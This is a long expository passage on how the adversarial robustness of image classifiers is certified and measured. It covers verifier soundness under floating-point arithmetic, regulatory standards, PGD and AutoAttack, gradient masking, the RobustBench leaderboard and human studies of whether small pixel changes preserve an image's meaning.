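for any attack within the budget. Each image that the model classifies correctly and that has a certificate stays correct whatever the attacker does. The worst the attacker can achieve is to make the model fail on all the others.

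The tester has only a sample of that population, but can use it to estimate a lower limit for the whole. Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 test images are correct and certified. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one, gives 99.9% confidence that the true share is at least 58.1%. If it is, no attack within the budget can push the expected accuracy on new images below 58.1%. Robust accuracy measured with a fixed set of attacks does not give a lower limit that holds for every attack within the budget.

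The result depends on two conditions. First, the true label must not change within the budget. Mangal and colleagues assume that images from different classes are at least 2ε apart, and they cite evidence that this holds on standard datasets. Second, new images must come from the same source as the test images, apart from the attacker's changes. The second condition often fails in practice. For example, a figure measured on photographs taken in sunshine does not guarantee the same performance on photographs taken in rain. The figure is also an average, so a model could reach 58.1% and still fail on every image of one class.

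A radius also means little on its own. Cullen and colleagues point out that an image with a certified radius of 2 may have all the other images in the dataset within that distance, or none of them.

### No formula for a pedestrian

The buyer of a driving system would probably prefer a proof that the model recognises every pedestrian. Stating this as a theorem requires defining the set of all images that show a pedestrian as a condition on pixel values, which nobody knows how to do. Such a definition would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, so the network would be unnecessary.

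Other kinds of system are easier to specify. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO, 2023), a standard on using formal methods to assess neural networks, gives the example of air traffic collision avoidance, where each input has a meaning. Engineers can state which values to expect in service and then try to prove a property for all of them. A single pixel's brightness has no such meaning. For face recognition, the standard describes an example domain (the set of inputs a system should handle) in words: faces should measure at least 40 by 40 pixels, and detection typically needs more than 70% of the face to be visible. A person can check a photograph against this description, but a verification tool would need it as a formula.

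Researchers therefore prove local properties around individual test images, and the standard warns that these guarantees do not extend to other samples, even from the same dataset. Testers know the true labels of the images they certify before deployment, but the system will probably never receive those exact images again. The system can also certify each image it receives in use, but the true label is then unknown.

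A formula can describe some changes beyond Lp distances. ISO gives the example of a picture of a car that must keep its label under every rotation of up to 5 degrees. A single number, the angle, describes each rotation, so a tool can compute bounds over all the angles. Mangal and colleagues count this in favour of Lp research, because its methods can bound changes in angle as well as changes in pixel values.

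They do not think anyone can formally specify similarity of meaning in general. A developer could train a second network to classify whether two images show the same thing. But an attacker might fool both networks at once, and any proof would depend on the unverified second network.

### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

Even a correct proof may apply to a slightly different network from the one in use, because most verification tools assume exact arithmetic, while computers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers to a fixed number of significant digits. In the common 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0. In the 64-bit format, it gives 1. The order of the operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both formats. Graphics processors divide long sums into parts, and the order can depend on the hardware, the software and the number of images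 in a batch.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two standards for verifiers. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds are correct for the network computed in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they cover every output the deployed network can produce. The paper proves that interval bounds computed with one order of addition can miss results that another order produces.

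To test existing tools, they built sabotaged versions of an MNIST network. Each had a few extra units that compute sums like the ones above. When the result indicates a particular number format or order of addition, these units switch the network to wrong answers. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another, running on a graphics processor, classified 0.11% correctly when given images one at a time and 98.11% when given batches of ten.

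The team then ran eight verifiers on these networks, including β-CROWN, which the winner of the verification competition builds on. All eight missed the trigger that depends on number format. They all caught the easiest of the three order-based triggers but missed the hardest, although that one never fired in any environment the team tried.

Such a network has to be built deliberately, so it matters how ordinary ones behave. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examines both kinds, using a Lipschitz certifier with formally verified code that computes in exact fractions. Lipschitz bounds are cautious, and in normally trained networks their slack is very nearly enough to absorb the rounding errors. Murray found false certificates for these networks only at radii of around two millionths or less. At the usual radii, such as 0.3 on MNIST, a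 search around the certified test images found none.

Murray then tampered with the MNIST network by adding one million to the output of every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes practically cancel, and the Lipschitz constants stay the same. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding the large numbers loses part of the small differences that decide the label. Clean accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found another ordinary image within that radius that the network labelled differently. On a CIFAR-10 network with the same kind of tampering, at least 370 certificates (7.9%) were false.

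The remedy is to demand a larger margin. Instead of checking that the margin exceeds K·ε, Murray's certifier checks that

margin > K·ε + E,

where E is a bound on how much rounding can change the comparison anywhere within the radius. On the untampered MNIST network this lowered certified accuracy only from 95.40% to 95.17%. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 35.95% to 16.96%, and measurements from a 64-bit run of the network brought it back up to 27.52%. At the usual radii the new certifier rightly certifies nothing on the tampered networks. In 16-bit arithmetic it certifies nothing at all, and so far it handles only networks with fully connected layers, in which every unit receives the outputs of all the units before it.

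Another approach is to verify the program code that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that code verification tools scale poorly to large networks, and that the usual file formats for sharing networks omit details such as the number format. Murray lists α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT among the tools that assume exact arithmetic throughout.

Rounding is therefore a small worry for a team that trained its own network in the normal way and certifies it at the usual radii, but a serious one for a buyer who does not trust the supplier. Such buyers also have the most reason to ask for a certificate.

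### What regulators mean by certification

Engineers and regulators use "certification" to mean a judgement about a whole product, in which somebody checks it against a list of requirements and takes responsibility for the result. A proof about pixel changes could be one of many pieces of evidence for that judgement. Cullen and colleagues observe that organisations following established frameworks for information security and AI risk are expected to monitor risk continuously. They consider it an open question how a certified radius should be used in that process.

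Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state the level of accuracy and the accuracy metrics in the instructions for use and, where appropriate, take measures against adversarial examples. The article sets no robustness metric, perturbation budget or pass mark. It leaves measurement to future benchmarks and methods, and the European Commission is to encourage their development.

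These duties do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026 and moved their start date to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in its Annex III (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). For high-risk AI inside products that other EU safety laws cover, they start in August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they mainly bought time.

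The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the chapter of the AI Act that contains Article 15. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that the consultation began in November 2025 and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to incorporate the general framework into the rules for particular aviation domains. EASA's summary of the first proposal does not mention a robustness metric or threshold.

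The ISO/IEC 24029 series is more specific about method. Part 1 (ISO, 2021) is a technical report that gives an overview of ways to assess robustness. Part 2, the standard on formal methods, has been in force since August 2023. To use its stability criterion, an assessor must state the domain, the possible outputs and the property to prove. The assessor may ask whether the variation stays under a chosen threshold or how large the stable region is. The assessor must also know the correct output, so the criterion still requires labels.

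Part 3 covers statistical methods and is still a draft. Voting on it had closed by the end of April 2026. The circulated text (ISO, 2025) allows several measures, including the drop in performance under changed conditions, the share of failed tests and the estimated probability of a failure. An organisation must set a threshold for its chosen measure before testing and justify it in writing. If the result is better than the threshold, the system counts as robust in that respect. A classifier whose accuracy falls from 95% to 88% in fog would therefore pass if the company had chosen to tolerate a drop of ten percentage points, but fail if it had chosen five.

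The draft suggests measuring adversarial robustness by the misclassification rate at a fixed maximum perturbation. It names some attacks as examples but prescribes neither an attack nor a maximum perturbation. It is stricter about rounding than most research papers. When a developer adapts a network to new hardware, the draft recommends statistical tests of whether the change in arithmetic has moved the results past the thresholds. These tests must account for the reordering of calculations where it applies. After deployment, the organisation must regularly collect data from actual use and test the network against the same thresholds again, at intervals that depend on the risk.

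## How far can accuracy under attack be trusted?

Most large classifiers have no certificates, so their robustness scores come from attacks. An image counts as robust whenever the attack fails, even though a better attack might have succeeded, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that how close the bound is to the true figure depends on the attack.

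Occasionally both a lower and an upper bound on a network's true robust accuracy are known. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, includes a CIFAR-10 network with a certified accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy under attack of 32.64% at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two. The leading network has an accuracy under attack of 73.71% and no certificate. Its true robust accuracy could logically be anywhere from 0% to 73.71%, and the only reason to think it is near the top of that range is that good attacks have failed to lower the measured accuracy further.

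### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack is *projected gradient descent* (PGD). It uses the gradient of the loss, a list of numbers that shows how quickly the loss would rise if each pixel value increased slightly. Software can compute the whole list with one backward pass through the network. The attack moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, then computes a new gradient and repeats. For an L-infinity budget, the update rule is

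x_next = Proj( x + α · sign(∇L(x, y)) ).

Here α is the step size, and "sign" keeps only the direction of each gradient entry (+1, −1 or 0). Proj, the projection, moves any value that has left the allowed range back to its edge. The attack often starts from a random point within the budget.

The first two-input network in the section on certificates has a margin of −x1 + 3·x2 − 0.1 around the input (0.6, 0.4). The loss rises as the margin falls, so each step of the attack raises x1 and lowers x2. The attack starts from the input itself and takes steps of 0.05 within a budget of 0.15.

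| Step | Input | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.60, 0.40) | 0.5 |
| 1 | (0.65, 0.35) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0.70, 0.30) | 0.1 |
| 3 | (0.75, 0.25) | −0.1 |

The third step changes the label. With a budget of 0.1, the projection would hold the attack at (0.70, 0.30), and the attack would fail. Linear relaxation proved that the image is safe in this case. Without that proof, a tester could not tell whether the attack failed because the image is safe or because the search was poor.

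Adversarial examples are harder to search for in deep networks. Croce and Hein (2020) found in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that PGD's results depend heavily on the step size, which normally stays fixed even if the search stops making progress. The loss also tends to level off after a few steps, so running 1,000 iterations is little evidence that an attack was strong.

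### Gradient masking

PGD can also fail because of *gradient masking*, where a model has adversarial examples but its gradients do not lead to them.

A gradient-based attack can fail by accident. PGD usually maximises the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the softmax score of the correct class. If a model's logits of 2, 1 and 0 are multiplied by 1,000, the predicted label stays the same, but the computer rounds the softmax scores to exactly 1, 0 and 0. The calculated gradient is then zero for every pixel, so PGD never leaves its starting point. The model looks perfectly robust, although it is exactly as vulnerable as before.

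Croce and Hein describe a CIFAR-10 defence with a clean accuracy of 81.30%. An improved version of PGD using the cross-entropy loss lowered accuracy only to 79.67%, while other attacks lowered it to about 40%. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make PGD far more effective.

Gradient masking inflated many early results. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine uncertified defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the paper's attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partially. The other two defences used adversarial training.

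The broken defences hid their gradients in several ways, and attackers can get around each one. Some defences included a step with no usable derivative. The attacker can run the image through the real defence but calculate the gradient as if that step were a similar, smooth function, a technique called BPDA. Others transformed the image at random, so the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. Others ran long repeated computations that made the gradient vanish or explode, which the attacker avoids by rewriting the problem in different variables.

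Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs. A black-box attack should not beat a white-box one, because the white-box attacker knows more. A single-step attack should not beat one that takes many steps, and random sampling should not find errors that gradient-based attacks miss. Allowing larger changes to the image should cause more errors. With no limit on the changes, accuracy should fall to zero, since the attacker can replace the picture entirely. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of machine learning in voting, applied this last check to a small network and found that accuracy was still 16% under one common attack, which means the attack was broken and the 16% is not evidence of robustness.

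However, these checks can miss masking. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise the habit of treating a passed checklist as proof that a defence is sound.

Recent defences still have this problem. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a defence based on image compression kept 78.84% accuracy under white-box PGD, about the same as with no attack. Black-box PGD lowered it to 48.76%, a clear warning sign that the white-box result was unreliable, and a BPDA attack lowered it to 0.98%. Another defence combines several resolutions of the image with the network's inner layers. Its inventors reported robust accuracies of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, but *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reduced these to 11% and 14%.

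### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein wanted a test that works without tuning. Their *AutoAttack* runs four attacks with fixed settings.

- **APGD-CE** is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget. At set checkpoints it halves the step if progress has been poor and continues from the best point found so far.
- **APGD-DLR** runs the same search with a different loss and aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
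- **FAB** looks for the smallest change that produces an error, also for nine wrong classes.
- **Square Attack** is a black-box attack. It tries random changes, keeps those that help, and uses up to 5,000 queries per image. It needs no gradients, so masking them does not stop it.

The DLR loss is designed to withstand the rescaling problem. In its basic form it is

DLR = −(correct logit − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit).

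For logits of 2, 1 and 0, this gives −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 leaves the result at −0.5, so the attack still has a gradient to follow.

Each attack runs only on the images that the previous attacks failed to get misclassified, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. Using varied attacks matters because their results can differ widely on the same model. On one CIFAR-10 model, accuracy was 89.48% under APGD-CE and 0% under APGD-DLR. On another, FAB had no effect, while Square Attack reduced accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%.

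Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported for all but one model, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 of them. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' model fell only from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

Fixed attack settings make scores easier to compare, because nobody can make a defence look good by tuning the attack badly. PGD alone can also rank models in the wrong order. In *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), which compares fast adversarial training methods, SSAT scored 51.46% on CIFAR-10 under 50 steps of PGD, compared with 46.31% for ordinary PGD training. Under AutoAttack, SSAT fell to 38.33% and PGD training only to 44.33%.

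*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) calls AutoAttack "widely considered as the most reliable evaluation benchmark". AutoAttack's inventors proposed it only as the minimum test for a new defence.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

A fixed test cannot account for every defence. An *adaptive attack* is designed for a particular defence, based on how that defence works. By 2020 nearly all new defence papers tried adaptive attacks, but these were often weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defences they examined. The defences came from leading conferences, and most had already been tested with adaptive attacks.

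One of these was k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs are kept, so the loss changes abruptly and the gradient describes it only very close to the image. Its inventors designed it this way to defeat gradient attacks, and reported 50.0% robust accuracy for an adversarially trained version. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image, which smooths out the abrupt changes and reveals the overall slope. After 100 attack steps using this average, robust accuracy was 0.16%. Adversarial training alone would have done much better, so adding k-Winners-Take-All made the model less robust.

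In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy worked against all thirteen defences, and concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language models can write attacks that break published image defences. Success is easy to check by measuring accuracy on the attacked images. The paper describes the task as hard but feasible for the models of early 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, so I would not rely on the 2020 conclusion.

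### RobustBench

RobustBench applies AutoAttack to every model it lists. Its organisers, Croce and colleagues, run the attack themselves rather than rely on the developers' figures. They exclude models whose gradients are generally zero, models with random components, and models that run an optimisation loop while classifying, because these features often make standard attacks fail without making the model more robust. Each entry needs a public paper, and its developers must share the trained network or accept the label "unverified".

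The organisers also check for masking. If Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient-based attacks have finished, the software warns that the result may be unreliable. Anyone can submit a stronger attack, and the leaderboard then shows the lowest known robust accuracy beside the AutoAttack score.

In the April 2026 copy of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for L-infinity changes of up to 8/255, the top network, from 2024, has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. The highest robust accuracy was 65.87% in late 2020 and 71.07% in 2023. An ordinary network, listed for comparison, has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4/255, the robust models in *VanillaBench* (2026) have robust accuracies between 26% and 64%.

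The leaderboard's corrections show how far AutoAttack can be off. Three of the largest concern additions to networks that were already on the list.

| Addition | Original network | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the current leader | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on a 2023 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block, on a 2021 network | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

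MeanSparse alters the internal activations of a trained network, and a neural ODE block replaces part of the network with a differential equation. All three additions seemed to help under AutoAttack, but under better attacks each model was less accurate than the network it was built on. The attack on MeanSparse used BPDA, and the one on the neural ODE model reused adversarial examples made against the original network.

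The largest correction is to k-Winners-Take-All. Its inventors reported 52.4% accuracy under attack for the version on the leaderboard. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one reduced it further to 7.40%.

Only these four of the 98 defended entries have fallen by more than half a percentage point since their AutoAttack evaluation. That is encouraging for ordinary adversarially trained networks, which make up most of the list. But a score changes only if somebody tries a better attack, and the entry rules exclude many of the defences on which AutoAttack would do worst. A gain of two or three points from an unusual new component deserves suspicion if it has been tested only with AutoAttack.

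### Unreliable attack code

Two teams can also get different results from different implementations of the same attack. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. It limited every attack to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. A limit on iterations would have been unfair because some attacks use several passes per iteration or restart many times.

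Their measure, *optimality*, covers all budgets at once. For each attack they plot robust accuracy against the perturbation budget and calculate the area under the curve, which is smaller for stronger attacks. They then build a reference curve from the smallest successful change that any of the attacks found for each image. With ρ for clean accuracy and ε₀ for the budget at which the reference curve reaches zero,

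optimality = (ρ·ε₀ − area for this attack) / (ρ·ε₀ − area for the reference).

Suppose clean accuracy is 90% and the reference curve reaches zero at a budget of 0.1, so ρ·ε₀ is 0.09. If the areas are 0.05 for the attack and 0.04 for the reference, optimality is (0.09 − 0.05)/(0.09 − 0.04), or 80%. A score of 100% means that the attack matched the best result on every image, but all the attacks may have missed a smaller change.

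Averaged over the CIFAR-10 models, the original code for APGD scored 97.5% for L-infinity changes, while the version in the ART software library scored 77.5%. For L1 changes, where the budget limits the sum of all pixel changes, the scores were 90.9% and about 26%. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) uses the L1 figures to warn against trusting ready-made attack code. ART scored lower because, by default, it restarted the attack five times and used up its passes before it could try smaller budgets. The gap would probably be smaller with unlimited computation.

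The original code is not always the best either. On ImageNet with L-infinity changes, it scored 39.1%, against 97% for a version in another library that used the DLR loss by default. Some other implementations crashed because of programming errors. No attack scored 100% on average, which supports combining several, as AutoAttack does. A robust accuracy is hard to interpret unless the report also names the attack code, the loss and the amount of computation.

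### Model size and training data

A leaderboard ranking would not show which training method is best even if every score were exact. Pan and Yao point out that the top entries differ in network design, training time and data. The current leader used 300 million synthetic images, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

In RobustBench's entries, a change in training data or network size can shift robust accuracy by more than the gains claimed for many new methods. In one 2020 paper, the same large network reached 65.87% robust accuracy when trained with extra data and 57.14% without it. The networks from *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) all used 100 million synthetic images, but the smallest reached 58.50% and the largest 66.10%. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) sorted six million synthetic images into ten groups by how closely they resembled real ones,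 and robust accuracy differed by up to 4% depending on the group used.

Differences in model size also distort how much clean accuracy robust models appear to lose. The leader's clean accuracy is only 1.1 percentage points below that of the ordinary network on the list, which is much smaller. *VanillaBench* compared robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary models of the same design and found clean-accuracy gaps of 4.8 to 7.8 points.

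Pan and Yao's benchmark removes these differences by reimplementing more than twenty training methods with the same network, a small ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, the same training schedule and no extra data. Under these conditions, the leading methods scored nearly the same. PGD training with weight averaging, which averages the network's weights over the course of training, came first with 50.49% accuracy under AutoAttack. Three other methods scored between 49.89% and 50.10% in less than half the training time. Without weight averaging, PGD training scored only 44.33%, so averaging mattered more than the choice among the best methods.

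Pan and Yao also suspect that very large synthetic datasets inflate scores, because some generated images may closely resemble test images. This would be a more serious problem than an uneven comparison, since the model would do worse on truly new images. They base this suspicion on earlier work and do not test it in the benchmark.

A method that wins a controlled comparison on a small network with 50,000 images may not win on a large one with 300 million, and a developer who wants the most robust network available should still look at the leaderboard. But the benchmark also shows how much a method's results vary between training runs, which a list of single trained networks cannot show. Pan and Yao trained every model three times from different random starting points, and for one method, ELLE, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 averaged 32.46% with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. A lucky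 run of such a method could look respectable on a leaderboard. This variation is separate from the sampling error that comes from using a limited number of test images.

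## Does a small pixel change always leave the picture's meaning intact?

Lp tests score a model's answer on an altered image against the original image's label, which is fair only if that label still fits. If an attack makes a blurry horse look like a dog, a model that answers "dog" is marked wrong even though people would give the same answer. Researchers usually assume that a small limit on pixel changes prevents this.

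### Same distance, different picture

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter tested the assumption in three online studies with 399 participants (*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, 2018). Each participant chose one of ten labels for each of 25 images. One group saw unaltered images, and another saw adversarial examples meant to fool only a network. The remaining participants saw images with changes of about the same size, designed to fool people as well.

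For the L0 study, a team member edited 75 MNIST digits by hand and changed 4.48% of the pixels on average, compared with 4.90% for the ordinary attack. For the other two studies, software altered CIFAR-10 images by a fixed amount, keeping one set structurally similar to the originals and making the other as dissimilar as possible. The table shows how often people chose the original label.

| Distance and size of change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
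|---|---|---|---|
| L0, 4% to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity, 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

People who saw the hand-edited digits were nearly as confident as those who saw the originals, and the majority answer was wrong for all 75. Large pixel distances can also be misleading, because a slight rotation leaves a picture looking the same but can change single pixel values by 0.87 out of a possible 1.

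These budgets are large by current standards. An L-infinity change of 0.1 is about three times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. Sharif and colleagues accept that smaller changes might not be able to fool people, so it matters whether 8/255 is small enough to rule that out.

### How far can more computation go?

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained the network that leads the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. They also estimated how much more robust such networks could become with more computation. They adversarially trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic images from generators of varying quality. They then fitted *scaling laws*, formulas that predict the loss from the size of the network and its training set. For synthetic images with the same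 statistics as real ones, one of these laws is

loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The loss combines performance on clean and attacked images.

Halving the first two terms takes about 18 times as many parameters and 20 times as many images, or more than 350 times the computation. The last term is constant, so robust accuracy should level off at about 90%, which is the paper's conversion of a loss of 0.48. With images from the best generator the team had, the formula gives a limit of about 84%.

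The law was useful for short-range predictions. It indicated that an earlier record holder was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. A network less than a third of that size, trained with the same amount, scored 71.59% under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the larger one.

The long-range prediction is less certain. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, even with unlimited data. That would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors, and is several hundred million times the computation used for their best network. Another formula in the paper has a floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which gives a plateau of about 87%. Both formulas describe one family of networks and one style of training, and a better method could change the curve.

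### What people saw in the failures

A plateau below 100% could result from a flaw in the formula, so the team examined the network's failures. Under AutoAttack, the network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and the AI model GPT-4 labelled these attacked images and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then labelled the clean versions, and each did at least 21% worse on the attacked ones.

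The team counted an image as *valid* if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. The other 727 images, 28% of the failures, were *invalid*, meaning they no longer showed a recognisable example of the labelled class. For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the labellers gave the same wrong answer. The rest showed no clear object.

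The paper also reports that people fail on about 10% of adversarial images, but this is a share of the whole test set. It assumes that people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the network got right. Combining these with people's average result on the other 2,629 images gives a human accuracy of 90.46%.

This is close to the predicted plateau, but the two figures measure different things. The plateau is for networks facing attacks designed against them, while the people saw images designed to fool one particular network. The study was very small, and all three people were on the research team. They also made mistakes on the clean versions, so the attack may not explain every invalid image. The 28% is best read as a rough estimate for one network, one dataset and one budget.

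Another defence provides some informal support. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) attacked the multi-resolution defence mentioned in the previous section, which Fort co-invented. Fort showed a lecture audience two of the successful attacks within 8/255, along with a short list of classes. Most people made the same mistakes as the model, taking a house for a road and the sea for a mountain. Because the two images were hand-picked, they show that this can happen but not how often.

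### A leaderboard with a lower ceiling

If the human estimate is about right, the leader's 73.71% should be compared with roughly 90%, which reduces the gap from 26 points to 17. Bartoldson and colleagues also propose removing invalid images from the benchmark, which raises the leader's score to 79.49% and the estimated human score to 96.46%.

The same correction may not fit every network on the leaderboard, because AutoAttack produces different images for each one. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier evidence that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. The share of invalid failures may therefore grow as networks improve, in which case the leaderboard would understate progress most at the top. A 20-point gap between two models is still meaningful, but a half-point gap between two leading models could come entirely from mislabeled images.

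A score near 100% would be a bad sign, because the model would have to keep classifying pictures as "horse" when people confidently call them dogs.

### When a model is too stable

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) calls this fault *excessive invariance*. In one of its examples, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but overly stable models still classify it as a 3. This is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example, which changes the model's output but not the true label.

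To make such images, their program searches for the most similar digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and changes the original to look more like it, within the budget. A team member also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the altered images. At an L-infinity budget of 0.4, at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new label for 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones.

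The team then tested a model with a certified accuracy of 87% at this budget. The model gave the original label on 96% of the program's 100 images, which an Lp test would count as success. But it agreed with people's labels on only 63% of these images, and on 12% of the handmade ones. The certificates are mathematically correct, but many guarantee an answer that people would call wrong.

An altered image need not resemble anything in a standard dataset. This weakens the forecast by Mangal and colleagues, which relies on the distance between images of different classes in such datasets. With a budget of 0.4, an attacker can draw grey strokes on a black background and fade white strokes to light grey. With 0.5, they could turn every digit into the same grey square.

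Adversarial training with larger perturbation budgets made networks agree with people less often on these images. Every robust model that Tramèr and colleagues compared did worse than an ordinary network. Training on rotated and shifted digits helped, but the resulting models still did worse than the ordinary network.

A smaller budget makes it less likely that an allowed change alters the picture's meaning, but it leaves other failures untested. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, using an L2 change of 19. Random noise of the same size is invisible. A model robust to every change of that size would have to call the pineapple a goldfinch. A much smaller budget excludes the pineapple but also leaves the model untested on the harmless noise.

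Current ImageNet models are robust only to far smaller changes, so excessive invariance has been demonstrated mainly on MNIST. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies large changes that leave a model's answer the same, and calls it an open question whether robustness to small changes helps against them.

### Robust models and human categories

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether robust models divide images into classes much as people do. They generated 1,008 images, each designed to make two robust ImageNet models confidently disagree. For example, one model might label an image "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels.

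The four models used to design the images matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average had to be 50%, because each choice could match exactly one of the two models. Individual models could still have scored higher, but none did clearly better than the others. Seventeen other robust models, not used to design the images, agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Models with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people significantly more often.

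These results don't contradict the models' robustness scores, because the images were not small alterations of photographs. They show that training models to give stable predictions near photographs does not determine where the boundaries between classes should be.

### Learned distances

Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect measure of distance, which would solve this problem, is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Such a measure would place every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class, so a program could label any new image correctly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

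Imperfect measures of visual similarity may still help. The widely used LPIPS measure compares the internal activations that a trained network produces for two images. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) proposed LPIPS as a budget for attacks and found that it correlated well with how easily people noticed changes. An LPIPS budget allows a wider range of changes than a pixel budget, including shifts in colour and shape.

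However, the distance now depends on a network that an attacker can also fool. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, tested such measures on a task where people had judged which of two images was more like a third. A leading measure, DreamSim, agreed with people 96.2% of the time, but only 0.5% of the time after an attack that changed the third image by at most 4/255. Measures built on adversarially trained networks did much better, and the best still agreed with people 87.2% of the time under attack. But their robustness was trained and tested with Lp budgets, which again assumes that small pixel changes preserve a picture's meaning.

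A low LPIPS score also doesn't show that the label still fits. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), attacks within 8/255 averaged an LPIPS of 0.067, slightly below the 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing, but some were visible on close inspection. *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* (2026) treats LPIPS as a measure of fidelity to the original and says claims about preserved meaning need a separate evaluation. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine image-quality measures because they can disagree and attackers can exploit them.

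### Budgets based on human recognition

Another option is to ask people directly whether a change alters the picture's meaning. Sharif and colleagues suggest setting a separate limit on the size of the change for each image, since a faint change can ruin one picture and leave another clear. Asking people measures the right thing, but it takes a lot of work, and the result depends on who they are and what task they are given.

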